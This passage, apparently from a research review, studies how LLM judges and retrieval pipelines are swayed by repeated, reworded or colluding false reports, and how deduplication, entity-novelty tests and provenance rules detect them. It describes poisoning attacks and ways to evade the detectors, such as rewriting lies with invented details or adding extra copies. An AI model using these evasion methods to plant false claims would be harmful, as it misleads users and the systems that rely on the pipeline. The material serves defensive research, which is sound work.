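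| Resistance from prior knowledge | Reports move the model little on known facts, whether they are true or false | Supply well-documented evidence of real changes, and measure how many true updates the model accepts |

One model can show several of these patterns. When forced to give a verdict, Gemini Pro responded mainly to wording, but when it could answer "Unsure", it also responded to the number of copies. Anyone who finds a ceiling should therefore test again with an "Unsure" option before concluding that copies make no difference. If the ceiling remains, merging copies will achieve little, because the first report has already settled the verdict. Metales and colleagues saw this in a simulated news stream, where removing copies helped Gemini Flash least. Requiring a second origin would address the problem, but it would also delay or lose true stories that only one outlet has.

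If a model responds to the number of reports, the builder can change either the evidence or the model. Schuster and colleagues changed the model, training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether a table appeared once or twice. Together with a prompt about source credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79%, even for types of source absent from the training. They tested it on one small model, and it requires access to the model's weights. Merging copies works with any model, but a filter that catches only matching text would miss reworded copies, which are the most persuasive repetitions for a model that responds to wording.

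Resistance from prior knowledge is the hardest pattern to judge, because it looks like success in any test that contains only falsehoods. A model that resists for this reason needs better evidence of real changes, and the results on stated accuracy suggest that a source's track record can help provide it. The pipeline should take that record from its own data, because an attacker can falsely describe a page as reliable.

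## Finding reports that share an origin

To merge copies before a model reads them, a pipeline has to identify them. Reports rarely come with a record of their origin, so the pipeline usually has only their text, outlet and date to work with. Metales and colleagues built two detectors that use the text, one to find matching wording and the other to find matching names, numbers and quotations.

### Matching wording

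The wording detector first removes boilerplate, meaning any line that occurs in at least 20 articles of the collection. This raised the share of genuine matches in the researchers' labelled sample from 82% to 97%, but the detector then missed seven genuine pairs it had found before.

Next, the detector takes the first 2,000 characters of each article and cuts them into overlapping pieces of five words. Using the full text changes the share of linked articles by only half a percentage point. The 2,000-character limit can miss agency copy printed below a locally written opening. Comparing the last 2,000 characters as well finds some of this copy, but also matches articles that share only a closing disclaimer.

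Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two texts as the number of distinct pieces that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. The sentence "The mayor said on Monday that the bridge will close" has six five-word pieces, from "the mayor said on Monday" to "that the bridge will close". If an editor changes "close" to "reopen", only the last piece changes, so the two versions share five of seven distinct pieces, a similarity of 0.71. If the editor instead changes "Monday" to "Tuesday", five of the six pieces change, and the similarity is 1/11, or 0.09.

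A full article has several hundred pieces, so changing one word makes little difference. But a rewriter who changes a word in almost every run of five words leaves almost nothing to match. The example also shows that similar wording can carry contradictory claims, since "close" and "reopen" are opposites.

Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons. MinHash shortens each comparison by reducing every article to 64 numbers, each produced with a different hash function. The hash function assigns every piece a fixed, effectively random number, and the software keeps the smallest one in each article. Two articles have the same smallest number only if the lowest-numbered piece across the two articles appears in both. Every piece is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity, or 5/7 for the "reopen" example.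 *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) sets out the argument for texts with repeated words. The share of the 64 numbers that match estimates the similarity *J* with a standard error of √(*J*(1 − *J*)/64), which is about 0.06 when *J* is 0.6.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It divides each article's numbers into bands and compares two articles only if they match on every number in at least one band. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of four numbers. Two texts with similarity *s* match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶, which is 0.89 for a similarity of 0.6 and 0.025 for a similarity of 0.2, so the software skips nearly all unrelated pairs.

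The news detector links two articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity is at least 0.6, and joins linked articles into chains. If A matches B and B matches C, all three are in one chain, even if A and C do not match. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) groups documents in the same way to clean training data, then keeps one document from each group. Chaining could connect articles that have little in common, but this was rare in the news sample. Among chains of three or more articles, 5% contained a pair with similarity below 0.6, and none contained a pair below 0.3.

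To measure what the detector misses, the researchers made edited reprints and rewrites of 200 articles. For the reprints, they removed the dateline, agency credit and first line, and cut the last 30% of the text, much as newspapers edit agency copy. The detector linked 92% of these to the originals. For the rewrites, they asked phi4 to retell each article as another newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of these to the originals, and it also linked none of the rewrites that Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced from the same prompt. The median similarity between a phi4 rewrite and its original was 0.04.

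Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, report a similar gap for groups of six planted passages that support one false answer. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-identical passages but no group of reworded ones. This result is largely due to the benchmark's design, because all its reworded groups had an overlap of at most 0.60, the filter's threshold. But an attacker can make the same selection by discarding any rewrite that the filter would catch.

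### Matching names, numbers and quotations

A rewrite that keeps the facts of a story has to keep most of its names and numbers. A reporter who covers the event independently usually adds new ones, such as another witness or a different figure. The entity-novelty test of Metales and colleagues measures this difference. For an earlier report *o* and a later report *r* on the same topic, the novelty of *r* is

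N(*r* | *o*) = (items in *r* that do not occur in *o*) / (all items in *r*)

The items are names, places, dates, amounts and quoted passages in the first 2,500 characters, and each distinct item counts once. The researchers extracted the names and numbers with spaCy, a free language-processing library. The test flags *r* as a copy of *o* when the novelty of *r* is below 0.4, a threshold the researchers set before the first run.

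Suppose the first report on the bridge contains four items: the mayor's name, the bridge's name, Monday and a repair cost of €12 million. A rewrite repeats all four and adds the name of the town. One of its five items is new, so its novelty is 0.2 and the test flags it. Another reporter's story mentions the mayor, the bridge and Monday, but also names a bus driver, quotes her and gives the number of passengers affected. Three of its six items are new, so its novelty is 0.5 and it counts as separate.

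To find out how often the test mistakes independent reporting for copying, the researchers collected 250 pairs of articles that appeared to cover the same event. Two of the researchers labelled the pairs without seeing the test's scores and agreed on 225. The table combines those labels with the results for the model-written rewrites.

| Later report | Flagged as a copy | Median novelty |
|---|---|---|
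| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% | 0.21 |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | Not given |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% | Not given |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% | 0.31 |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 17% (11 of 63) | 0.57 |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% (1 of 100) | 0.68 |

To make some rewrites look like original reporting, the researchers told phi4 to invent three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotations. About a quarter of these rewrites got past the test. An attacker could invent more, but each invention is another detail that someone might check.

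The 17% is the more serious weakness for ordinary news. Journalists who work from a press release or an agency story tend to add names and figures, so their articles score almost as high as independent ones. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of these articles and 86% of the rewrites with invented details, but it would also flag 5 of the 100 independent reports. The test is good at detecting when a language model has reworded one article, but not at detecting shared origins in general.

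The formula also doesn't account for what the reports assert. "The minister confirmed the sale" and "the minister denied the sale" contain the same items, so a pipeline that keeps only the earliest report of each chain could discard a later denial. The pipeline should check that two reports agree on the claim before merging them. The test also flags any report that contains no names, numbers or quotations, so it is unsuitable for very short texts.

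### Simpler measures and embeddings

Two common alternatives, TF-IDF and embedding models, need no list of names. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen rewrite as more copy-like than a randomly chosen independent report. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the last two columns, the researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 167 comparison pairs.

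| Detector | AUC, rewrites against 100 independent reports | Plain rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word overlap | 0.92 | 6% | 11% |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 64% | 55% |
| GTE-large embedding | 0.94 | 75% | 63% |
| Gemini embedding | 0.97 | 61% | 42% |
| Names and numbers only | 0.99 | 91% | 78% |
| Names, numbers and quotations | 0.98 | 91% | 68% |

Including quotations in the test did not improve it on plain rewrites and made it worse on rewrites with invented details, because an invented quotation counts as new information. A builder can leave quotations out.

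The entity-based scores clearly lead in the last two columns, but the comparison set behind those columns is noisy. When the researchers checked 40 of its pairs by hand, only 11 were independent reports of the same event, and 21 concerned different events. On the 100 carefully labelled pairs, TF-IDF did as well as the entity-novelty test. It also takes little compute, so if a pipeline already computes it, it is worth trying before adding anything more elaborate.

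Embeddings have difficulty identifying reports that share an origin because independent reports of the same event also have similar meanings. Lee and Kim found that an embedding filter set to catch 98.6% of their reworded groups also flagged 12.1% of legitimate passage pairs on the same topic. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 1.8% but lowered detection to 85.8%. Li, Guo and Xu (2026) had the same problem in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, where seven embedding models separated poisoned search results from clean ones with AUCs between 0.657 and 0.740.

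The ranking changes for articles that journalists derived from the same source. Five-word overlap had the highest AUC for these, at 0.90, because some of them keep long passages of the original. TF-IDF reached 0.80 and the entity-based scores only 0.61 to 0.63. A pipeline that handles news and machine-written text therefore needs both a wording detector and an entity test. Even together, they will miss many articles that a journalist has thoroughly rewritten from a press release.

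### Showing the judge one report per chain

Once the reports are grouped into chains, the pipeline can show the judge only the earliest report from each. Metales and colleagues first tested this in a simulated news stream. Over 30 days, a judge received reports on 500 true claims and 171 lies, and the researchers then trained a small language model on the claims the judge accepted. Each lie had one original report and ten copies. True claims came from one, two or three independent sources, each with a realistic number of reprints. The researchers simulated the detector instead of running it on this text, linking each copy to its chain with probability 0.92, the recall measured on edited reprints.

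| Judge | Copied lies accepted: all reports | Copied lies accepted: one per chain | True claims accepted: all reports | True claims accepted: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| phi4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The filter reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. It has to run before the judge decides, because removing repeated claims from the training data made little difference. A model trained on every copy learned 86% of the lies about invented people, compared with 83% for a model trained on each claim once.

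The wording detector made no difference against rewrites, and phi4 still accepted 67% of the lies. The entity-novelty test reduced this to 41% when the simulation drew each miss independently. The gain is modest even though the test catches 91% of rewrites, because at least one of ten copies will usually get through, and the judge then receives at least two reports.

Real misses were less evenly spread. The researchers had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and the test missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the articles would have had at least one missed rewrite, but only 15% did. Whether the test missed a rewrite evidently depended more on the original article than on chance. When the simulation used these clustered misses, phi4 accepted 20% of the reworded lies. Twenty articles rewritten by one model are too few to show that other attackers would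 produce the same pattern.

The second experiment ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles. The researchers inserted each claim as a sentence after an article's first line. They put copied lies in real reprints, reworded lies in the phi4 rewrites, and colluding lies in pairs of independent reports on the same event. The judge still read only the outlet's name and the claim, so the articles affected the result only through the detectors.

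| Claims accepted | phi4: all reports | phi4: one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports | Llama 3.2: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, copied | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Lies, rewritten | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Lies, rewritten with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Lies, collusion | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True claims | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The figures for copied lies are partly circular, because the researchers had used the wording detector to find those chains of reprints and it was almost certain to link them again. The figures for rewrites do not have this problem and are better evidence, although the same 20 groups of rewrites carried all 171 lies. Part of the improvement over the simulation arises because a rewrite that does not match the original can still join the chain by matching another rewrite.

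With the filter, Phi4's acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points, and Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, nearly a third of its earlier rate. Wrongly merged sources explain little of this drop, because the detectors merged only 12 of 1,038 independent chains. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones, and the filter removed that effect for both.

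The filter had almost no effect on collusion, because colluding outlets remain in separate chains and the judge sees both reports.

### Why counting chains is not enough

Without the judge, a rule that accepts any claim appearing in two separate chains accepted 57% of the copied lies in the simulated stream. This is almost exactly the rate implied by the detector's recall. If the detector links each copy with probability 0.92, independently of the others, it links all ten with probability 0.92¹⁰ = 0.43. It therefore misses at least one with probability 0.57, and a single missed copy counts as a second chain, so the rule accepts the claim.

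The attacker gains by sending more copies. At the same recall, the chance that at least one escapes detection is 34% for five copies, 81% for twenty and 98% for fifty. To keep that chance to 5% with ten copies, the detector would need a recall of about 99.5%. The chance is lower when misses cluster, but clustering gives a builder no guarantee.

The rule also rejects true claims that have only one source. These made up half of the true claims in the simulation, and the rule accepted 50% of true claims overall. When single-source claims made up 80% of the true claims, it accepted 22%. Counting raw reports was worse, since a threshold of three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

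On the real articles, requiring two chains stopped nearly all the copied lies and 90% of the plain rewrites, but it accepted 45% of the rewrites with invented details and 99% of the colluding lies. The number of chains is useful evidence for a judge, but a rule that accepts any claim with two chains lets an attacker succeed by fooling the detector once or by persuading one other outlet to cooperate.

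### Identical reports with different histories

Better detectors would reduce these errors, but some cases cannot be settled from the reports alone. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves this for two reports. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant creates many identities. Bara is concerned with reports that appear to add support but contribute no information beyond those already received.

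Suppose a claim has even prior odds, and two reports, each with reliability *p*, both assert it. If the second report is an exact copy of the first, the correct posterior is *p*. If the reports are independent, it is *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). An aggregator that sees only the reports receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and that answer cannot equal both posteriors. Its best compromise is halfway between them, which leaves an error of half the gap:

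δ(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²])

At a reliability of 0.7, the two correct posteriors are 0.700 and 0.845. Their midpoint is 0.772, so the unavoidable error is 0.072. Picking the answer at random does no better on average. Knowing the sources' reliability does not help either, because the proof already assumes it is known.

The error grows beyond 0.072 with more reports. Ten agreeing reports justify a posterior of 0.70 if they are all copies and 0.9998 if they are independent, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.15 in one of the two cases.

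The theorem applies when both histories would have produced the same reports. Text detectors can still be useful for long articles, which often contain traces of copying, such as a shared run of words or an identical list of names. A one-line answer such as "Lima" contains no such trace. Someone who knows how often agreeing reports in a particular collection are copies can also choose an estimate that is right on average, though it will be too high for the copies and too low for the independent reports.

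Bara also tested what happens when wording and origin conflict. A small language model read synthetic memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. In each of 200 cases, four reports came from either one memo or four different memos. Separately, a program replaced the explanation in each report with template text, using similar or different wording across the four reports, and left the estimates unchanged. A deduplicator then grouped explanations with similar embeddings.

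A perfect deduplicator would ignore wording and find one group when all the reports came from one memo and four groups when they came from four, a difference of 3. Changing the origins shifted the average number of groups by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while changing the wording shifted it by 1.425. At a threshold chosen to balance the conditions, the deduplicator merged 62% of report pairs from different memos when their wording was similar, and separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when their wording differed. No other threshold brought the larger of these two error rates below 85%.

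This design made the near-zero effect of origin almost inevitable. The program wrote the template text without reading the report's own explanation or estimate, so the text that the deduplicator compared held no information about which memo a report came from. Bara describes the experiment as a stress test. It shows that a deduplicator can rely on wording alone, but not how often real reports would make it fail so completely. The results on real news are better evidence of that. In those tests, the detectors often succeeded with rewrites by models and mostly failed with rewrites by journalists.

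### What recorded provenance adds

A provenance record can list a report's origins when the text does not. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) propose a strict rule for using such records in an agent's memory. Two entries count as independent only if each has at least one recognised origin and they have none in common. Ten summaries of one web page therefore count as one source, however different their wording. An entry with no recorded origin cannot corroborate anything, so an attacker gains nothing by deleting the record. The rule defines independence but is not a proven defence. He and Yu tested their software on 24 hand-written cases, and the software lacked the full origin tracing that the rule requires.

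*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured the benefit of grouping evidence by known origin. Its agents explored graphs in which several routes, such as a result, a conclusion and a table entry, could lead to the same observation. On 200 fictional claims, Qwen3-4B's stated probability rose by 7.47 percentage points when the number of routes it saw to one observation went from one to five. Grouping the routes by origin cut the increase to 0.05 points. Displaying source identifiers left it above 7 points, even with an added instruction to count distinct origins. Two of the other three models became less confident when they saw redundant routes, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

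The experimenters knew every origin because they had built the graphs. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond far less to relayed reports when the prompt stated where each report came from, but left finding those origins as a separate problem. A pipeline can solve part of that problem by logging which documents each of its own agents read and which reports went into each summary. For outside material, Metales and colleagues suggest using the same clues as journalists, such as agency credits, company ownership, publication times and shared mistakes, though they did not test them.

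Outside records can also be false. Bara points out that if a pipeline gives more weight to independent sources, a source has a reason to hide what it copied. A digital signature can prove who issued a report, but He and Yu stress that it does not prove that the issuer is honest or independent. Two colluding outlets could each publish an invented interview and sign it. Their records would show two recognised origins with nothing in common, and would satisfy the rule. Honest sources may also be unable to supply a record, for example because a journalist promised not to name an informant. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two reports have separate origins, without revealing those origins, but leaves the design of these proofs to future work.

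Even a complete and honest record covers only the dependence that someone knew about. Separate datasets may sample the same population, and separate sensors may suffer the same interference. A language model asked only to paraphrase a report may also alter it using something it learned in training, which a list of retrieved documents would not show. Two reporters might interview two officials who had read the same mistaken memo. The record would correctly list two interviews but omit the memo if neither reporter knew about it.

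## Weighing reports that share an origin

After a pipeline groups its reports by origin, it must decide how much each group counts. It can count every report in full, count one report per origin, or give the later reports partial weight. Counting every report in full is right if the reports' errors are independent, and counting only one is right if the later reports are exact copies. Many real groups fall between these cases, because people or models working from the same document share some errors and make others independently.

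Suppose several analysts work out a company's revenue from its annual report. One of them may misread a table, and a second reading may correct the mistake. But if the report overstates revenue, every careful reader will repeat the overstatement, and only a separate document, such as bank records, can expose it. Two readings of one document therefore provide more information than one reading, but less than reading two separate documents once each.

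### The shared-origin model

Bara turns this into a formula for numerical estimates. Let Θ be the true revenue and *E* the figure that the document supports:

*E* = Θ + ε

The error ε belongs to the document, so everyone who reads it inherits the same one. Report number *i* then adds a reading error of its own:

*Rᵢ* = *E* + ηᵢ

Both errors average zero. Their variances, meaning their average squared sizes, are σ² for the document error and ν² for the reading error.

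Averaging *m* reports does not reduce the document error, because all of them share it. The reading errors partly cancel, leaving an average with variance ν²/*m*. The average of the reports therefore has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*m*, which cannot fall below σ² however many reports there are.

For comparison, *n* reports from separate documents would have an error variance of (σ² + ν²)/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of reports:

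*m*_eff = *m* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)], where ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

Here ρ is the share of a single report's error variance that comes from the document, which is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports on that document. If ρ is 0, all *m* reports count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the effective number of reports rises towards a limit of 1/ρ as *m* grows. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples in which people from one household or village give similar answers.

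Bara estimated these quantities on 100 invented companies, using the same type of memo and the same small language model (Anthropic's Haiku class) as in the deduplication experiment. Each memo gave the revenue of one business segment directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth on an earlier quarter. The model had to work out the total and often made mistakes. True revenues averaged about 500, and Bara built an error with a standard deviation of 50 into the memos. The estimates were σ² = 2,519 and ν² = 5,108, so ρ was 2,519/7,627, or 0.33.

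The model so far assumes that reading errors are independent. But one language model reading the same memo several times is likely to repeat an arithmetic mistake. If the reading errors of two reports have correlation γ, part of the reading error no longer cancels, and ρ becomes (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²). Bara estimated γ at 0.719, which raises ρ to 0.81. The table applies the formula to both values of ρ.

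| Readings of one document | Effective number, reading errors independent (ρ = 0.33) | Effective number, reading errors correlated (ρ = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| Ceiling | 3.03 | 1.23 |

At the measured correlation between reading errors, no number of readings of one memo would be worth as much as one reading each of two memos, whereas about four would be enough if the errors were independent. A builder who can make more model calls should therefore use them to read new documents before rereading old ones. Effective numbers from different documents can be added as long as the documents' own errors are independent.

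The same discount can be applied to yes-or-no claims. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposes adding up the log-odds of the *m* reports in each group and multiplying the sum by 1/[1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]. For example, five agreeing reports with a reliability of 0.7 are each worth 0.847 in log-odds. With ρ at 0.33, they count as 2.16 reports, which gives a total log-odds of 1.83 and, from even prior odds, a posterior of 0.86. The posterior would be 0.70 if the reports were copies and 0.986 if they were independent. Wu presents the discount as a rule of thumb and did not fit ρ or test the discount. Bara shows that it is exact for normally distributed errors if all reports are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated.

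### More reports against more origins

To test what happens when a pipeline ignores shared origins, Bara compared several aggregators on 300 more invented companies. Each aggregator combined between 1 and 32 readings of a single memo into a revenue estimate with a 95% interval. The table shows coverage, the share of companies whose true revenue fell inside the interval, which should be 95%. It also shows the ratio of each aggregator's typical error to its stated standard deviation. The ideal ratio is 1, and a higher ratio means the aggregator was overconfident.

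| Assumption built into the aggregator | Coverage, from 1 to 32 reports | Typical error divided by stated error |
|---|---|---|
| All reports independent | Fell from 0.940 to 0.263 | Rose from 0.96 to 5.47 |
| Shared document error, independent reading errors | Between 0.850 and 0.940 | Below 1.46 |
| Shared document error, correlated reading errors | Between 0.940 and 0.953 | Between 0.95 and 0.96 |

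With 32 reports, the independence assumption produced intervals that missed the true revenue for nearly three-quarters of the companies. The estimates had barely improved, but the stated uncertainty had shrunk as if the reports came from 32 separate documents.

The second experiment held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos they were based on. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 under the independence assumption and 0.860 under the shared-origin model. The gap narrowed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos, one for each report, both aggregators had a coverage of 0.927 and the same typical error. The low coverage therefore comes from counting readings of one memo as though they were readings of many, rather than from the number of reports itself.

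The aggregator with correlated reading errors has weaker support than the rest of the experiment, because Bara decided to test it only after the simpler version had failed to match the data. On the 300 companies, the error variance of the averaged reports fell from 9,177 with one report to 7,510 with 32. If reading errors were independent, it should have fallen from 7,627 to 2,678. The version with correlated errors predicted the variance to within the margin of error at all six report counts. Bara had estimated its parameters on the other 100 companies, so the match did not come from fitting them to the 300.

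All the reports came from one model reading one type of invented memo, so the values of ρ and γ will not carry over to another pipeline. The form of the result probably will, because any reader that repeats its mistakes lowers the ceiling. Different models may share fewer mistakes than repeated readings by one model, but they still share many.

An auditor cannot estimate ρ for a pipeline from disagreement among repeated readings alone, because the readings also share errors. With γ at 0.719, only 28% of the reading-error variance comes from differences between readings. An auditor who looked only at disagreement would estimate that variance at about 1,400 when it was actually 5,108. Measuring the shared part requires documents whose correct reading the auditor already knows, and measuring the documents' own errors also requires cases where the truth is known.

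### Exact weights for yes-or-no reports

Unlike a revenue estimate, which can be nearly right, a report on a yes-or-no claim is either right or wrong. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact weights for a small case with yes-or-no reports. Two sources each hold one value, yes or no, and each issues three reports. Each source's value is correct with probability *a*, and each report reverses it with probability *e*, independently of the others. A wrong value corresponds to the document error in the revenue example, and a reversal to a reading error.

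Every report has a reliability of 0.65, but the researchers varied how much of the error comes from the source's value and how much from the reporting. They define the dependence δ as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, the source's value is always correct and each report has an independent 35% chance of reversing it. At δ = 1, the source's value is correct 65% of the time and all three reports repeat it without error.

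The calculation for δ = 0.3 shows how partial weights arise. There, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199. Three yes reports can come about in two ways: the source holds yes and no report reverses it, or the source holds no and all three reports do. Adding the two gives the probability of seeing three yes reports:

- If the claim is true: *a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³ = 0.387
- If the claim is false: (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³ = 0.135

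The three reports together have a likelihood ratio of 2.87, whose natural logarithm is 1.054. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, whose logarithm is 0.619. The three reports therefore provide as much evidence as 1.054/0.619 = 1.70 independent reports. With even prior odds, the posterior probability is 0.74 after these three reports, compared with 0.65 after one report and 0.87 after three independent reports.

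| Dependence δ | Added by the second agreeing report | Added by the third | Total for three agreeing reports | Total from *m*/[1 + ρ(*m* − 1)] with ρ = δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The formula for numerical estimates is exact at both ends of the range and gives the group slightly too much weight in between, by about 10% at δ = 0.3 and 7% at δ = 0.6. This error is small compared with the difference between 1.7 and 3.

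When three reports from one source split two to one, together they count exactly as much as one report for the majority side, whenever dependence is below 1. If two reports say yes and one says no, the probability of that pattern contains the factor *e*(1 − *e*) whether the claim is true or false. The factor therefore cancels in the likelihood ratio, leaving 0.65/0.35, the ratio for a single report.

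This result shows a difference between two rules that both seem to count each source once. One takes the earliest report from each source, and the other takes the majority of its three reports. The rules give the same answer when a source's reports agree. If the reports split two to one, the earliest is the minority report a third of the time, and the first rule then wrongly counts the source as supporting the minority answer.

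Shao and colleagues calculated how far each rule's probability is from the exact posterior. The table gives the mean squared difference, averaged over all patterns of reports and over prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Earliest report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
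| Majority from each source | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

After taking square roots, the typical error in probability at δ = 0.3 is about 0.15 for the earliest-report rule, 0.10 for counting every report and 0.07 for the majority rule. At δ = 0.6, the majority rule's error is about 0.03. The majority rule does better than the earliest-report rule at every dependence below 1, and better than counting every report at all the levels tested except 0. These figures are for the rules applied exactly, and exclude any mistakes a language model might make in following them.

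For a builder who knows which reports belong together but not how strongly they depend on one another, taking the majority within each group is the best default of the three. It loses nothing when the reports are exact copies, and it uses disagreement within the group, which is discarded if only the earliest report is kept. Metales and colleagues tested a filter that kept the earliest report of each chain. That filter also loses nothing on exact reprints, but it could lose information when journalists have each added their own checks to an agency story.

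The exact figures apply to two sources with three equally reliable reports each, and the calculation assumes that nobody chooses reports to manipulate the result. An attacker can control which report the earliest-report rule counts by publishing first, or control the majority in a group by adding enough rewrites. If a group contains contradictory reports and outsiders can add to it, flagging the conflict is better than settling it by either rule.

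### When the dependence is unknown

Engineers who combine position estimates from several robots or sensors face the same problem, because the estimates may draw on shared measurements that nobody has recorded. Their usual cautious answer is covariance intersection. It needs each estimate's own uncertainty but no information about how the errors are related. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, it chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and calculates

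1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P*[*wx*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)*x*₂/*P*₂]

The formula for independent estimates adds 1/*P*₁ and 1/*P*₂ without weights. The weights in covariance intersection sum to 1, so combining two equally uncertain estimates of one quantity never gives a more certain one. If each has a variance of 1, the combined variance is also 1, whatever the weights, while the formula for independent estimates gives 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of *c*, the true variance of the plain average is (1 + *c*)/2, so 0.5 is too small for any positive correlation and 1 is never too small.

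The method can reduce total variance when each estimate is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one report gives a company's revenue with a variance of 1 and its costs with a variance of 4, and another report has these variances reversed. With *w* = 0.5, the combined variance is 1.6 for each quantity, for a total of 3.2, compared with 5 for either report alone. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes choosing *w* to minimise this total or a related measure of overall uncertainty.

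The method is appealing because it guarantees that if neither input understates its own uncertainty, the combined estimate will not either, whatever the correlation between the inputs (*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods*, 2023). Its drawback is that it always allows for the worst case. *State Estimation* (2026) objects that the method treats all data as totally correlated and so cannot use whatever independent information they contain.

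Partial knowledge of how the errors are related reduces that drawback. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) analyses a variant that divides each estimate's error into a part that may be correlated with the other's and a part known to be independent. The method allows for unknown correlation only in the first part. Provenance records can supply this kind of knowledge, for example by showing that two reports cite the same agency story but that each reporter also interviewed a separate witness.

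A builder can apply the idea of covariance intersection to yes-or-no claims by averaging the reports' log-odds instead of adding them, although its proof does not carry over. With averaging, ten agreeing reports, each with a reliability of 0.7, leave the posterior at 0.70, which is right if the reports are copies but far too low if they are independent.

Averaging limits confidence, but repetition can still determine which side the result favors. If ten copies of one report support a claim and one independent report denies it, the average log-odds is 9 × 0.847/11 = 0.69, which gives a posterior of 0.67. The posterior should be 0.50, because each side has one origin. The pipeline still has to group reports known to share an origin before averaging across the groups.

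Covariance intersection also assumes that each report's stated uncertainty is accurate. The guarantee no longer holds when a planted report gives a false figure with very low uncertainty. The method protects a pipeline from counting honest evidence twice, but the pipeline needs other defences against deliberately false reports.

### A fixed threshold and a changing number of sources

Many pipelines accept a claim once enough sources assert it, without calculating probabilities. A fixed threshold becomes more lenient as the pipeline consults more sources, even when every source is independent. Wu calls this problem count-scale drift.

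Suppose a source asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the pipeline accepts any claim that at least two sources assert. The pipeline will accept a false claim 10% of the time with three sources, 34% with six, and 62% with ten, because more sources give more chances for two of them to be wrong.

Counting assertions leaves out the sources that considered the claim but did not assert it. Each assertion adds log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 to the log-odds, and each source that considered the claim without asserting it adds log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08. In Wu's example, the prior probability is 0.2 and two sources assert the claim. The posterior is 0.39 if the pipeline consulted three sources and about 0.001 if it consulted six.

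The lowest posterior log-odds that the counting rule accepts fall by 2.08 with each extra source consulted. They fall faster with better sources, because silence from a better source is stronger evidence against a claim. If sources assert 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the drop is 2.94 per source. This drift is harmless if a pipeline always consults the same number of sources, because the lowest accepted posterior then stays the same.

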